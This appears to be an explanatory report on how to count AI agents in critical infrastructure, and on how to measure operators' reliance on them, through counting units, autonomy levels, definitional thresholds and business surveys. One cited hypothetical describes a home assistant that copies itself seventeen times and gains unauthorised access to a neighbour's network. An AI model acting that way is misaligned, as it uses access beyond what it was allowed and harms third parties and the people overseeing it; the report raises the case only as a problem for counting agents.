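# Measuring how many AI agents are deployed and how far critical infrastructure relies on them

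## AI agents, critical infrastructure and the two quantities to measure

An AI agent is an AI system that can use tools to take actions, such as running code or sending payments, as well as produce text. Critical infrastructure means the sectors and systems whose failure would seriously harm a country, such as power, water, health and payments. As operators in these sectors start to use agents, governments and regulators want to know how many agents are at work (deployment) and how badly essential services would suffer if those agents failed (reliance). Reliance is much harder to measure than deployment.

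Some American states began asking how utilities use AI in the autumn of 2026. On 17 September New York's Public Service Commission ordered the state's utilities to report on their use of AI twice a year, starting within 60 days. Officials called the order one of the first efforts of its kind in the country (WXXI News, *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*, 2026). The regulators saw a risk in "growing dependency" (Walton, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*, 2026). In Connecticut the attorney general, William Tong, and the state's consumer counsel petitioned the utility regulator for a full account of utilities' AI systems, the human oversight of each and the outside vendors involved. Tong's office knew that utilities were using AI, but the extent of that use was not public (WSHU, *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies*, 2026).

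### What an AI agent is

California's grid operator, CAISO, has piloted a tool that is a modest example of an AI agent. CAISO serves 32 million consumers and about 80% of the state's electricity demand, according to its *Key Statistics* (2026). Companies must send it a request to take a power line or a generating unit out of service for maintenance. Engineers check every request by hand, because a mistake in one can carry over into the studies and markets that depend on it.

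The tool, OATI Genie, takes over part of that checking. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan's *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management* describes how CAISO intends it to work. A large language model works with software that retrieves past requests, operating procedures and public price data. The tool compares a new request with those records, flags anything unusual, works out which parts of the grid the outage would affect and recommends a next step. Engineers can also ask questions, such as which requests could limit a particular transmission path tomorrow, and get answers that cite the relevant records. CAISO's operators still make the final decision.

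Each time the software fetches a record, it makes a tool call, which is an agent's use of an outside function, such as reading a file or sending an email. The software's autonomy level, meaning how far it acts without a person directing or approving its steps, is low. If, hypothetically, CAISO let Genie send incomplete requests back to the companies on its own, its autonomy level would rise even if the model stayed the same. Whether Genie counts as an agent without that permission depends on the definition, and *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* (Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) reports no consensus on one.

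A chatbot only produces text. POWER, a trade magazine, gives the example of chatbots that tell customers during an outage when their electricity may come back. A wrong answer misleads the customer but changes nothing on the network. The same chatbot becomes an agent if it can also open a repair order or credit an account.

An older machine learning model does one job, with the input and output fixed in advance by its designers. For example, one model marks cracked utility poles in photographs, and another flags unusual entries in security logs, a task operators have had software for since the 1990s. A person or another program then deals with the result.

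Conventional automation needs no AI. For example, a simple controller keeps a water tank at the right level by adjusting the pump in proportion to the gap between the target level *r* and the measured level *y*. The pump command is *u* = *K*(*r* − *y*), where *K* is a constant that an engineer picked. The controller runs day and night without anyone's approval, and a town might lose its water without it. So a system can run independently of people and be important to a service without being an AI agent. An engineer can write down beforehand how the controller will respond to any reading, whereas an agent works out its own sequence of steps from instructions in ordinary language. Tabassi and colleagues point out that an agent's behaviour also often varies from one run to the next.

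Counting agents requires keeping these categories apart, but the records often make that impossible. In *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, a workshop report with funding from Microsoft, Crichton, Ji and colleagues (2024) reviewed what US federal agencies had written about AI in the sectors they oversee. It was often unclear what type of AI a passage referred to. For example, the Department of Energy discussed AI that could help control energy infrastructure without specifying whether it meant generative AI (models that produce text, images or code) or traditional models. New York's order improves on this by covering the type of AI, such as machine learning or generative AI, but a utility could answer "generative AI" for both a chatbot and an agent.

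### What counts as critical infrastructure

The usual definition of critical infrastructure in US law covers systems and assets so vital that their incapacity or destruction would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, or public health or safety. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) traces this definition to a 2001 statute. CISA, the federal agency that coordinates the protection of this infrastructure, lists 16 sectors in *Critical Infrastructure Sectors*: chemicals; commercial facilities; communications; critical manufacturing; dams; the defense industrial base; emergency services; energy; financial services; food and agriculture; government services and facilities; healthcare and public health; information technology; nuclear reactors, materials and waste; transportation systems; and water and wastewater.

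The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2022/2557 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) covers eleven sectors: energy, transport, banking, financial market infrastructure, health, drinking water, waste water, digital infrastructure, public administration, space, and the production, processing and distribution of food. The American list has no separate sector for space, and the European list has none for chemicals, dams or the defense industrial base. A statement such as "20% of critical infrastructure operators use agents" (an invented figure) would therefore refer to different sets of operators under the two lists.

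Operators to question are also easier to list in the EU. Member states had until 17 July 2026 to identify the individual critical entities in each sector, working from a common list of essential services, according to Industrial Cyber's *EU Commission publishes list identifying critical entities for key sectors*. In the United States, a company may have to work out for itself whether it belongs to one of the 16 sectors, which *Scope Issues For Cos. To Consider Ahead Of Cyber Rules* (Brown, Brown and White, 2026) describes as a challenge for organisations that face new federal rules on reporting cyber incidents.

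It also matters where in an operator's systems an agent runs. Office systems handle email, billing, payroll and customer records, while operational technology is the computers that monitor and control physical equipment, such as pumps and switchgear. Crichton and colleagues found no explicit example of generative AI in operational technology in the material they reviewed in 2024, and only limited use of older AI there, partly because operators feared causing errors. That evidence is two years old and comes from documents rather than site visits, so it is a poor guide to control rooms now. In *Load-Bearing* (2026), Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky write that AI is becoming essential to managing the energy grid, but they mean all kinds of AI, not agents in particular.

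An agent outside operational technology can still cause harm. Genie does not open switches, but if engineers came to accept its recommendations without much checking, an error in its reading of a maintenance request could affect which lines are out of service on a hot afternoon.

### Deployment and reliance

Deployment means using an agent in real work, not just having access to one, piloting one or planning to use one. Published figures often don't separate deployment from the rest. In April 2026 the consultancy Deloitte surveyed executives from 60 investor-owned US utilities and found that 38% of the utilities, or about 23, were "piloting or deploying" agentic AI, according to T&D World's *Deloitte: Utilities Increasing AI, Geospatial Investments to Strengthen Grid Resilience*. The number that had deployed it could be anywhere from zero to about 23.

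Statements of intent are even further from deployment, because a company can hold such an intention for years without running an agent. The Direction générale des Entreprises' *Agentic AI* (2026), a French government publication drafted by the research institute Inria, drew on a consultation of 30 companies in the G7 countries. Of these, 25 (83.3%) expressed a "very strong" intention to explore or invest in agentic approaches.

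Reliance is how much of a service would be lost or degraded if the agent stopped or acted wrongly, given the available substitutes. Reliance can differ greatly from deployment, as two invented cases show.

Suppose an electricity company has 400 agents that write up meetings, file expense claims and sort the internal post. The agents' supplier has an outage, and all 400 stop. Staff complain and write their own minutes, but no customer notices.

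Suppose a water company uses one agent to read the alarms from its pumping stations at night, pick out the ones that matter and send a repair crew. Two people used to do this work, but the company closed their night desk a year ago and both have since left. If the agent stops overnight, nobody reads the alarms, and part of the town has no water by morning. If it keeps running but misreads the alarms, the crew spends the night at the wrong station.

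A regulator who ranked these companies by number of agents would inspect the wrong one. The water company's reliance also rose sharply on the day it closed the night desk, although its number of agents did not change. Pendleton and colleagues worry about this mechanism on a national scale, because they expect AI to displace human labour gradually, which would leave fewer opportunities for people to step in. A full measure of reliance includes criticality (how important the agent's function is to the essential service) and substitutability (how quickly and fully people or another system could take over).

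Agent counts can also rise because of how software is designed. OATI built Genie from many small agents so that its engineers could validate each task separately, and one agent only extracts keywords from outage reports. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* quotes a plan to expand the agent library so that "eventually we'll have hundreds of agents available", but CAISO's operators would still be using one advisory tool.

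### Who needs the numbers

Supervisors have more operators than inspectors and must decide which ones to inspect first. The New York commission also plans to use the utilities' reports to work out what future regulation it needs. MeriTalk's *CISA Strategy Prioritizes Proactive Cyber Defense, Highest-Risk Infrastructure* reported that CISA's October 2026 strategy directs resources to the infrastructure whose disruption would do the most harm, and that the agency will help the White House build a National Risk Register to identify and quantify such risks. Reliance is the useful quantity for that kind of ranking. A count of agents mainly helps estimate how much work an inspection will take.

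Emergency planners need a list of the functions that would stop if AI agents lost their outside connections, and an estimate of how long staff could cover each one. CISA's CI Fortify initiative urges operators to prepare for isolation, which means cutting operational technology off from outside suppliers, telecommunications networks and the operator's own business systems while keeping essential services running. *CISA Launches CI Fortify Initiative to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* (Collins, 2026) describes this as a defence against cyberattack. Many agents call a model in a supplier's data centre, so an operator that isolated its control systems during an emergency would immediately lose any such agent.

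An operator's board has to decide whether to keep a manual fallback staffed and whether to pay for a second supplier. Both cost money every year and look wasteful until something fails. Boards may not be getting the information they need to make these decisions. A participant in a workshop organised by Crichton and colleagues called AI risk a "hot potato" that executives toss to one another. If no executive is responsible for the risk, it is unlikely that anyone is measuring it.

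Researchers who study accidents need to know how many agents are deployed to interpret the number of incidents. For example, ten failures among 50 agents would call for a different response from ten among 5,000. Researchers who study correlated failures need to know which operators share a supplier to measure concentration, the extent to which many operators depend on the same few suppliers. The Direction générale des Entreprises says that a small number of providers dominate agentic AI, so one faulty model update could reach a hospital, a bank and a water company at the same time. How far the damage would spread is an open question. Kolasky observes in *From Code to Concrete* that recent technology outages have shown how poorly people understand the consequences of failures in digital infrastructure.

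### Indicators and four tests of a good one

An indicator is a quantity measured repeatedly in the same way to track something. Direct indicators measure the thing itself. For deployment, that could be the number of agents with live access to an operator's systems. For reliance, it could be the share of work that staff complete on time in a drill with the agent switched off. A proxy indicator stands in for something that nobody can observe directly, such as downloads of agent software for its use. Proxies are usually cheaper, and analysts can often collect them without the operator's cooperation. But they can also stop tracking what they stand for. Downloads, for example, rise when developers' automated systems fetch the same package every night, even if nobody new is using it.

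Four tests help to judge an indicator, whether direct or proxy:

- **Validity:** does it measure the thing it is supposed to measure?
- **Coverage:** does it take in all the operators and agents that matter?
- **Repeatability:** would another person, or the same person next year, get the same result from the same facts?
- **Timeliness:** does it arrive while the decision is still open?

The United States failed most of these tests when it tried to count its critical infrastructure. According to the Congressional Research Service, the National Asset Database grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, after the Department of Homeland Security asked states and territories for nominations. The entries included petting zoos and water parks alongside nuclear power plants, so the total was not a valid measure of critical assets. The department's inspector general found no assurance that the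 list included the truly critical assets, which is a failure of coverage. San Francisco listed its light rail system as one asset, while New York City listed its subway stations individually, so the counts were not repeatable either.

Later reforms cut the list sharply. By May 2021 a successor programme had 1,404 assets, 88 of them in the top category, and it judged nominations against thresholds for deaths, economic loss, length of evacuation and effects on national security. But the criteria kept changing, which made years difficult to compare, and some states declined to take part because of the cost and technical difficulty. In 2022 CISA and other users told government auditors that the results were of little use. A count of agents could also be of little use, since officials would again be asking many organisations to list things that each defines for itself.

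Timeliness is a harder problem for agents than it was for dams, which stay in place between surveys. Under New York's twice-yearly schedule, a utility can switch on an agent the day after filing its report, and the regulator may not learn of it for about six months. More frequent reporting would shorten this delay but add to the burden that drove some states out of the asset programme.

Attaching consequences to an indicator can also make it less reliable. Tabassi and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. They are discussing performance tests of AI systems, but the law applies just as well to an inventory of agents. If regulators first inspected the utilities with the most agents, a utility could report ten cooperating agents as a single system. Nobody could call the entry false unless the form defined "agent".

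## Choosing what counts as one agent

An operator could truthfully give a regulator very different figures for how many AI agents it uses, depending on whether it counts products, configured agents, software identities, user accounts, running instances, sessions or tool calls. The operator also has to decide how much a system must do by itself to qualify as an agent.

### Seven units and one utility

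A hypothetical electricity utility licenses one agent product. Its staff have used it to set up 12 agents, for jobs such as matching invoices and drafting outage notices. Eight of the agents each have their own login to the utility's systems and the other four share one, which makes nine identities. The utility has given accounts to 600 employees, who start 16,000 sessions in a month with 20 eight-hour working days. On average, a session lasts 15 minutes and involves 20 tool calls. In every session, the main agent starts three helpers that run until it finishes.

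Sessions start at a rate of 16,000 ÷ (20 × 8) = 100 an hour. Each lasts a quarter of an hour, so about 100 × 0.25 = 25 sessions are open at once. Each session has four instances, so about 100 instances are running at a typical moment.

| Unit | Count at the invented utility | Period | Who can count it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 1 | On a given day | Anyone with purchase records; for the whole market, anyone with public information |
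| Configured agent | 12 | On a given day | The utility's IT department, the platform's supplier |
| Software identity | 9 | On a given day | Whoever runs the login system |
| User account | 600 | On a given day | The IT department, the supplier's billing department |
| Running instance | 100 | At a typical working moment | Whoever hosts the software |
| Session | 16,000 | Per month | The supplier, and the utility if the product keeps logs |
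| Tool call | 320,000 | Per month | The supplier, the owners of the tools |

The utility therefore has anywhere from one agent to 320,000, depending on what counts as one agent. The last two rows also need a stated time period, since a year's tool calls would come to almost four million.

A count of products shows which suppliers an operator or a market uses. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) counted products using public information and correspondence with developers. It gave each named system one entry, regardless of version or configuration, and listed 67. A product with ten users counts the same as one with ten million, so the total can't show how many agents are at work. The Center for AI Policy's *New Analysis of AI Agents Highlights a Serious Lack of Safety Oversight* (2025) nevertheless treated the list as evidence of an exponential rise in the number of agents.

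A configured agent is a product set up for a particular job, with its own instructions, tools and permissions. This is probably what most managers mean by "an agent". Microsoft (2026) reported on 17 November that organisations had registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365, its management platform, since May. That count can include agents that nobody uses any more and leave out agents that nobody registered. According to IT-Administrator's *Agent 365*, employees install tools such as OpenClaw or Claude Code on their own machines without the IT department's knowledge. The total also depends on how developers divide up the work. For example, the outage tool at California's grid operator contains many small agents.

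Forecasts have the same weakness. The consultancy Gartner predicts that the average Fortune 500 company could have more than 150,000 agents in use by the end of 2028, up from fewer than 15 in 2025 (Quickenden, 2026, *Microsoft “leads” Gartner “AI Agent Management Platform” Magic Quadrant*). Without a stated definition of one agent, nobody could check this prediction in 2028.

A software identity is the credential other systems use to recognise an agent. Security teams need to count identities because permissions attach to them. Microsoft now automatically issues an identity to each agent on the outside platforms it supports, which makes agents easier to tell apart from people. But an identity count misses agents that act through an employee's own login, and it counts agents that share a credential, like the four at the invented utility, as one.

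Suppliers often bill by user account, so accounts are easy to count. They show how many people can reach an agent. Agent 365 costs $15 per user per month, and IT-Administrator explains that one licence covers a person who manages, sponsors or gets help from agents. If every such person went from one agent to fifty, the number of licences would stay the same. An account also doesn't show that an agent is deployed, since its holder may never open the product. An agent started by a timer may have no user at all, so a count of accounts could miss it.

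Instances are the hardest unit to define. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a fictional home assistant that gets permission to speed up an internet connection and launches seventeen copies of itself, which consult models from other companies. When investigators call months later about unauthorised access to a neighbour's network, some of the software no longer exists. It is unclear whether to count this as one agent or seventeen. The article also cites a real model, Kimi K2.5, that can direct up to 100 sub-agents on one task. A count of instances shows how much is running at once, which matters for computing capacity, but it can change greatly within a minute.

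Arbel and colleagues distinguish two problems. "Thin" identification ties each action to a responsible person or organisation. "Thick" identification sorts AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals, which they consider an unsolved problem. To get around it, they propose a registered, company-like entity that people own and AI systems run. The law could then hold the entity responsible without counting the AI copies that run it. A regulator of utilities mostly needs thin identification, because the utility is already a registered entity.

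They also ask how much an agent can change before it becomes a different one. An annual count needs a rule for this. The simplest is to treat an agent as the same one as long as it does the same job, and to record any change of model or supplier in its entry.

A session is one run of work, from a request or trigger to the finish. Sessions measure use better than any of the units above, although a thirty-second lookup and a week-long project each count as one. Operators may not be able to count their sessions. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that 12 of 30 leading agent products offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user hit a limit.

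Tool calls are the unit closest to an agent's effects. A utility can separate calls that change something, such as issuing a repair order, from calls that only read an outage log. But the total number of calls can multiply without the agent doing any more work, as it would if a software update made the agent fetch records one at a time instead of in batches of fifty.

### The threshold problem

Even with an agreed unit, people counting agents have to decide which systems qualify. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, show that leading companies emphasize different properties when defining an agent. OpenAI's definition requires a system to accomplish tasks independently, while Anthropic's requires the model to direct its own process and use of tools. A program that runs a fixed list of steps unattended, using a language model for one of them, could meet OpenAI's definition but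 not Anthropic's.

Data on real systems show how much the cut-off matters. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) report a survey of people who build agents, run between July and October 2025. They recruited respondents through events and an online course linked to the University of California, Berkeley, and through professional networks, and gifts from companies including Amazon, Google and IBM supported the work. Of 306 respondents, 86 described a system in production or in a pilot, and 60 of those answered a question about how many steps the agent takes before a person intervenes. Of these 60, 47% said fewer than five and 68% said at most ten.

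A definition that required at least five unsupervised steps would keep about 32 of the 60 systems, and one that required more than ten would keep about 19. The sample leans towards the researchers' own contacts and the answers are a year old, so these proportions are a poor guide to agents in general today. But all 60 respondents thought they had built an agent, and a modest change in the threshold would exclude about half or two-thirds of their systems.

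### How the AI Agent Index draws the line

The 2025 AI Agent Index has one of the most explicit published thresholds. Staufer and colleagues required a product to meet all four of these agency criteria:

- **Autonomy:** it can do most of a task independently, though it may still rely on a person for critical decisions.
- **Goal complexity:** it can pursue a high-level goal without step-by-step instructions, and can reliably make at least three tool calls on its own.
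- **Environmental interaction:** it has write access to a computer and can choose which tools to use.
- **Generality:** it can handle vague instructions and adapt to new tasks.

A product also had to meet at least one test of impact: at least 10,000 searches, at least 20,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub if it was open source, a developer worth at least $1 billion, or a developer that had joined one of several industry groups or safety commitments. Finally, it had to be publicly available, usable without software engineering skills, and suitable for general-purpose tasks.

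The team used AI research tools to find 95 candidate products. They checked the list against the previous edition, an academic leaderboard and a commercial directory, and consulted two experts on Chinese products. They studied unclear cases in full before deciding whether to include them. Thirty products remained: 12 chat applications, 5 browser agents and 13 platforms for business workflows.

The 2024 edition had listed 67 systems, so the list shrank by more than half in a year when agents were spreading, because the criteria had changed. Staufer and colleagues wanted to cover fewer products in greater depth, and they dropped specialised agents. In the earlier edition, 50 of the 67 systems specialised in software engineering or computer use, and 18 came from academic labs. Few of those 18 would pass a test of market value or fame. The two totals therefore don't show how the number of agents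 changed. Applying the 2024 criteria to the 2025 products as well would have given a total comparable with the 67. A regulator who revises a definition should also count under the old one for at least one year.

The Index is also a poor template for counting agents in infrastructure. It leaves out tools that companies build for internal use and tools for a single field, and a control-room agent would probably be one of these. The California outage tool would fail the general-purpose requirement.

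It found that nearly all of the 30 products rely on three families of models, GPT, Claude and Gemini. The main exceptions are products from Chinese developers that have their own models. Ten utilities using ten different products could therefore all depend on the same model, even though a count of products would make them look independent. Nine of the 30 products let the customer choose between model providers, which makes switching easier, but an inventory still has to record the model in use.

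Developers publish little safety information about their agents. The team looked for eight kinds of safety information on each of 30 products and found nothing for 135 of the 240 entries. Developers of 25 products disclosed no results from internal safety tests, and only four products had safety evaluations of the agent itself, as opposed to the underlying model. The team contacted every company, but only four gave substantive comments. A regulator who wants these details about an agent in a power company will usually have to require their disclosure.

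### Five levels of autonomy

After using a threshold to decide which systems to include, an inventory can also grade them by autonomy. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels based on the role left to the user. The table applies these levels to a hypothetical agent that schedules tree-cutting near power lines.

| Level | User's role | The invented tree-cutting agent |
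|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The planner writes the schedule and asks the agent to look up particular lines. |
| 2 | Collaborator | The planner and the agent each draft part of it, and the planner can take over the agent's part. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent drafts the whole schedule and asks the planner for preferences and local knowledge. |
| 4 | Approver | The agent books the crews and stops only when it is stuck or needs a signature, for example to close a road. |
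| 5 | Observer | The agent books everything. The planner can read the log and switch the agent off. |

The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the five levels to decide how strictly a company should govern each agent, and traces them back to a ten-level scale for the remote control of undersea equipment. The levels of driving automation for cars are a better-known example of such a scale.

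An agent's level depends on how someone has set it up, so one product can span several levels. Staufer and colleagues put Claude Code anywhere from level 1 to level 4, depending on its settings. Business platforms are often at level 1 or 2 while staff design an agent and at levels 3 to 5 once it is running. A form should therefore ask for the level of each configured agent.

Reported levels can also be too low. Feng and colleagues warn that approvers may lose interest and approve whatever they are shown, in which case a level 4 agent works much like a level 5 one. They propose finding the least help an agent needs by having it attempt tasks alone, then giving it increasing help until it succeeds often enough. A utility may give its agent more or less help than this, so the test can't replace a record of what happens on site.

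### Four hard cases

**A scripted workflow with a language model inside** is a common design. In 16 of the 20 case studies by Pan and colleagues, developers had fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. One system helps clinicians get insurers' approval for treatment. It always looks up the coverage, reviews medical necessity and identifies risks, in that order, but it determines how to complete each step.

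The user's role is a weak guide to what counts as an agent, because a script can run unattended even if its model only rewrites one paragraph. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) grades systems by what the model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At successively higher levels, the model picks between branches, chooses tools and their inputs, decides whether to continue, and writes and runs new code. An inventory could reasonably count systems from the level at which the model chooses tools. This would exclude the script that rewrites a paragraph and include the insurance system if its model decides what to look up.

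**An agent that launches sub-agents.** Feng and colleagues allow the "user" to be another AI, so a sub-agent that takes orders for every action would be at level 1 even if no person is watching any part of the system. To avoid this, the inventory should grade the whole arrangement by the role of the nearest human and count it as one configured agent. A sub-agent deserves its own entry if it comes from a different supplier or also does a separate job, because it could then fail separately.

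**An agent hidden in bought software.** Suppose an update to a utility's maintenance software adds an agent that reorders spare parts. The utility may not know that it has an agent, let alone the agent's level. Staufer and colleagues describe agents built on business platforms as joint products in which neither the platform provider nor the customer can fully see the other's contribution. For 21 of the 30 products, they also found no documented practice of telling users or third parties that they were dealing with an AI. Only a declaration from the supplier will reliably reveal such an agent. The agent should then count at the utility, because that is where the parts would run out.

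A **protective relay** detects a fault on a power line and trips a circuit breaker within a fraction of a second. Nobody approves the action, so the relay would reach level 5 if judged by the user's role alone. But the five levels apply only to systems that already qualify as AI agents. A conventional relay, like the water-tank controller, contains no AI, so it isn't counted. The scale in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) has a level 0 for hard-coded tasks, which would suit the relay.

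### Relabelled software

Some counts of agents rise because suppliers relabel existing products as agents. Mitchell and colleagues found the word "agent" applied to everything from systems that answer a single prompt to customer support systems that work through many steps. Casper and colleagues rejected several products, including Talkdesk and IBM's WatsonX, because they were not meaningfully more agentic than the ChatGPT of the time. A year later, a product from the same IBM family, watsonx Orchestrate, was included in the 2025 list. The name alone doesn't show whether this reflects new abilities, new criteria or both.

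The commercial directory consulted for the 2025 Index lists more than 600 "agentic" products, while the Index includes 30. Much of the gap comes from the Index's requirements on size and general use, so exclusion does not mean that a product isn't an agent. Still, the gap shows how much a count can change when the supplier's own label is enough for inclusion.

Suppose the invented utility also has 40 old scripts that copy figures from billing to accounts, and their supplier renames them "finance agents". The utility's total rises from 12 to 52, although the scripts do the same thing as before. If agents attract inspections, suppliers also have a reason to change the name back to "automation". Tabassi and colleagues point out that terminology doesn't change what a system can do, and suggest asking which functions it performs. Because questions that rely on the word "agent" will pick up suppliers'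 marketing, a form can use factual questions instead: does a model choose between tools, can it change records or send instructions, and who has to approve?

### Matching the unit to the question

The unit counted should be one whose total would have to change if the answer to the question changed. Products and the models behind them suit the question of whether one supplier's failure could affect many operators. Identities suit the question of who or what can get into a control system. Accounts suit a question about how many staff have access to agents, and instances suit one about peak computing demand.

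Accident rates need a measure of activity as their denominator. Suppose two utilities each have 12 configured agents and ten incidents a month, but one runs 160 sessions in that month and the other runs 16,000. Their incident rates per agent are the same, but the first has a hundred times as many incidents per session. If the concern is wrong actions rather than wrong answers, tool calls that change something are an even better denominator than sessions.

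The configured agent in real work is the best unit to count for questions about reliance and for an inventory that has to serve several purposes. An operator can list these agents, name the job each one does and work out who would take over if it stopped working. Each entry can also record the product, the model, the identity, the autonomy level and the monthly number of tool calls. A regulator can later add up the entries to get most of the other totals, but could not work out the 12 jobs from a total of 320,000 tool calls.

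## Asking organisations: surveys and inventories

The most direct way to count agents is to ask the organisations that run them. A survey asks many organisations the same questions, while an inventory is one organisation's register of its own agents. Official business surveys have good methods but mostly don't ask about agents. Surveys by consultancies and software companies do ask, but their samples and questions are much weaker.

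### How a survey produces a percentage

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau publishes results from its Business Trends and Outlook Survey on the share of American businesses that use AI. That percentage depends on several methodological choices, and each can cause errors when a survey measures the use of agents.

The percentage describes a population of all US businesses outside farming that have employees and receipts of at least $1,000, as Bonney, Breaux and colleagues explain in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026). The survey would miss any agents that a city's own water department runs, because the department is not a business.

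The sampling frame is the list from which the survey draws its sample. The Bureau samples about 1.2 million businesses and contacts each one every 12 weeks for a year. From November 2025 to February 2026, it added a supplement of questions on AI. About 117,000 businesses, roughly 10% of the sample, responded in that period.

A low response rate distorts a survey most when users of a technology are more willing than non-users to respond. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 operators use agents, and 20% of users reply but only 10% of non-users do. That gives 20 replies from users and 90 from non-users, so the survey estimate is 18% when the true figure is 10%. Surveying ten times as many operators would not reduce this error if the response rates stayed the same.

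Surveys depend on respondents knowing whether their organisation uses agents. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026), reports that in late 2025 about 10–11% of the Bureau's respondents did not know whether their business used AI. Agents are harder to notice than AI in general, because a software update can add one. A mistaken "no" is worse than a "don't know", because the business is then counted as having no agents.

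Small changes in wording can affect the result a lot. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked about AI used in "producing goods or services", and since then it has asked about AI in any business function. Allen found that reported use in manufacturing was 7.5 percentage points higher in the new series, at more than double the old rate.

The reference period affects whether a survey counts agents that work irregularly. The Bureau's main question covers two weeks, so it could miss an agent that a utility runs only after storms. The supplement's six-month period would be more likely to include that agent, but it would also include pilots that ended months ago.

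Survey results also depend on how much weight each answer gets. Suppose a country has 90 small water companies with 20 staff each and 10 large ones with 2,000 each, and nine of the small companies and eight of the large ones use agents. Counting each company equally, 17% use agents. Weighted by staff, the figure is 74%, because the companies that use agents employ 74% of the workforce. Both figures are correct, but a regulator worried about supply would do better to weight by customers served.

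Allen's comparison of three American surveys from the end of 2025 shows how much these choices matter. The Census Bureau found that 18% of firms used AI. A survey of individuals found that 41% of workers used generative AI in their jobs. A survey of executives by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta implied that 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI. Allen thinks the main causes of these differences are probably the unit of analysis and the mix of firm sizes in each sample. Firms with at least 250 employees made up 27.4% of the Atlanta sample but only 0.9% of all firms.

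Later Census results suggest that firm size explains less of the gap than this implies. Weighting the Bureau's answers by employment raises its figure from 18% to only 32%, according to the working paper version of *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. Much of the gap to 78% must therefore have other causes, such as who answered and how they understood the question. Allen suggests that senior leaders may now feel pressure to report AI use.

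### What official surveys ask about agents

The US Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (2025) has no separate question on agents. It lists "virtual agents" only as an example of AI, alongside machine learning and voice recognition. The *Proposed Supplement Questions* for the first AI supplement, in 2023–24, included the option "Virtual agents or chat bots", which would have counted agents together with software that only produces text. The Bureau has since replaced that question.

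In September 2026 the Bureau proposed moving three AI questions into the regular survey, none of them about agents. The questions cover generative AI, AI's effect on total employment and its effect on new employees, according to Learn Laws' *Census Bureau Seeks Public Input on Expanded Business Survey* (2026).

The published figures therefore describe AI of every kind. The share of US businesses using AI ranged from 17% to 20% between December 2025 and early May 2026, according to the US Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). TechInformed, citing a US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper, reports just over 21% for the second quarter.

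The supplement did include a question that could be adapted to measure reliance on agents. Firms reported whether AI had performed tasks that employees used to do and, if so, whether the number of tasks was small, moderate or large. Bonney and colleagues report that 71% of the firms that had used AI this way chose "small".

In the UK, the Office for National Statistics reported in *Artificial intelligence in UK businesses* (2026) that 35% of businesses with at least 10 employees used AI in June 2026, up from about 12% in September 2023. The figure comes from a voluntary survey that 38,637 businesses answered, a response rate of 26.7%. Respondents pick from a list of technologies that includes large language models (18%) and image processing (6%) but not agents. The office plans to explore ways to measure "agentic workflows". Even with a question about agents, the survey would provide little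 information about infrastructure, because it excludes energy generation and supply, finance, public administration and publicly provided health care.

Eurostat, the EU's statistical agency, coordinates an annual survey of businesses that national offices carry out. In 2025, 20% of EU businesses with at least 10 employees used AI, according to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. Non-response is less of a worry where the law requires businesses to answer, as it does in Luxembourg according to STATEC's *Survey on the usage of information and communication technologies by enterprises* (2025). But the survey classifies AI by activity, such as analysing written language (11.8% of businesses), so an agent that reads a customer's email and then books a repair could be counted in the same category as a program that only sorts emails. The survey has also not covered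 financial companies since 2014. Separate surveys cover financial firms and US federal agencies.

One government survey asked about agents separately. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI Adoption Research* (2026) surveyed 3,500 UK businesses with at least five employees by telephone between February and May 2025. Interviewers asked to speak to the person responsible for technology, and asked whether the business was using each of five kinds of AI, "including piloting". Of the businesses surveyed, 16% used AI, and 7% of those used agentic AI, which works out to about 1% of businesses.

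That 1% is old and shaky. It rests on 59 firms, 16% of which were still piloting. In 100 longer follow-up interviews, few participants were familiar with the term "agentic AI". Another result suggests the same confusion, since 13% of the firms reporting agentic AI said they had used it for more than two years, or since the first months after ChatGPT's release. Some of them were probably describing older automation. The department warns that the survey can't detect "shadow AI", meaning tools that staff use without their employer's knowledge. The survey also grouped energy companies with farming, mining and manufacturing, and excluded public administration and health.

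### Surveys by industry bodies, vendors and consultancies

Organisations with a commercial interest in AI publish most of the figures on agents. The table compares five cross-sector surveys. Help Net Security covers three of them: one by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, in *Who owns AI agent access?*; one by Deloitte in *More employees get AI tools, fewer rely on them at work*; and one by Unisys, an IT services company, in *Cloud operations become the next big role for agentic AI*. The National covers a survey of chief information officers commissioned by Dataiku, which sells an AI platform. The consultancy EY published its own results in *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026).

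| Sponsor | Who answered | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance | 228 IT and security professionals, January 2026 | Whether the organisation uses agents in production | 15% did not |
| Dataiku | 685 chief information officers in eight countries | Number of agents in the organisation | 9% had more than 500 |
| EY, with Oxford Economics | 1,754 senior leaders at organisations that use agents, July–August 2026 | Whether agents make or approve material business decisions | 41% let them |
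| Deloitte | More than 3,200 business and IT leaders, mostly from large organisations, late 2025 | Movement of AI experiments into production; plans for agents | 25% had moved a significant share; nearly 75% planned to deploy agents within two years |
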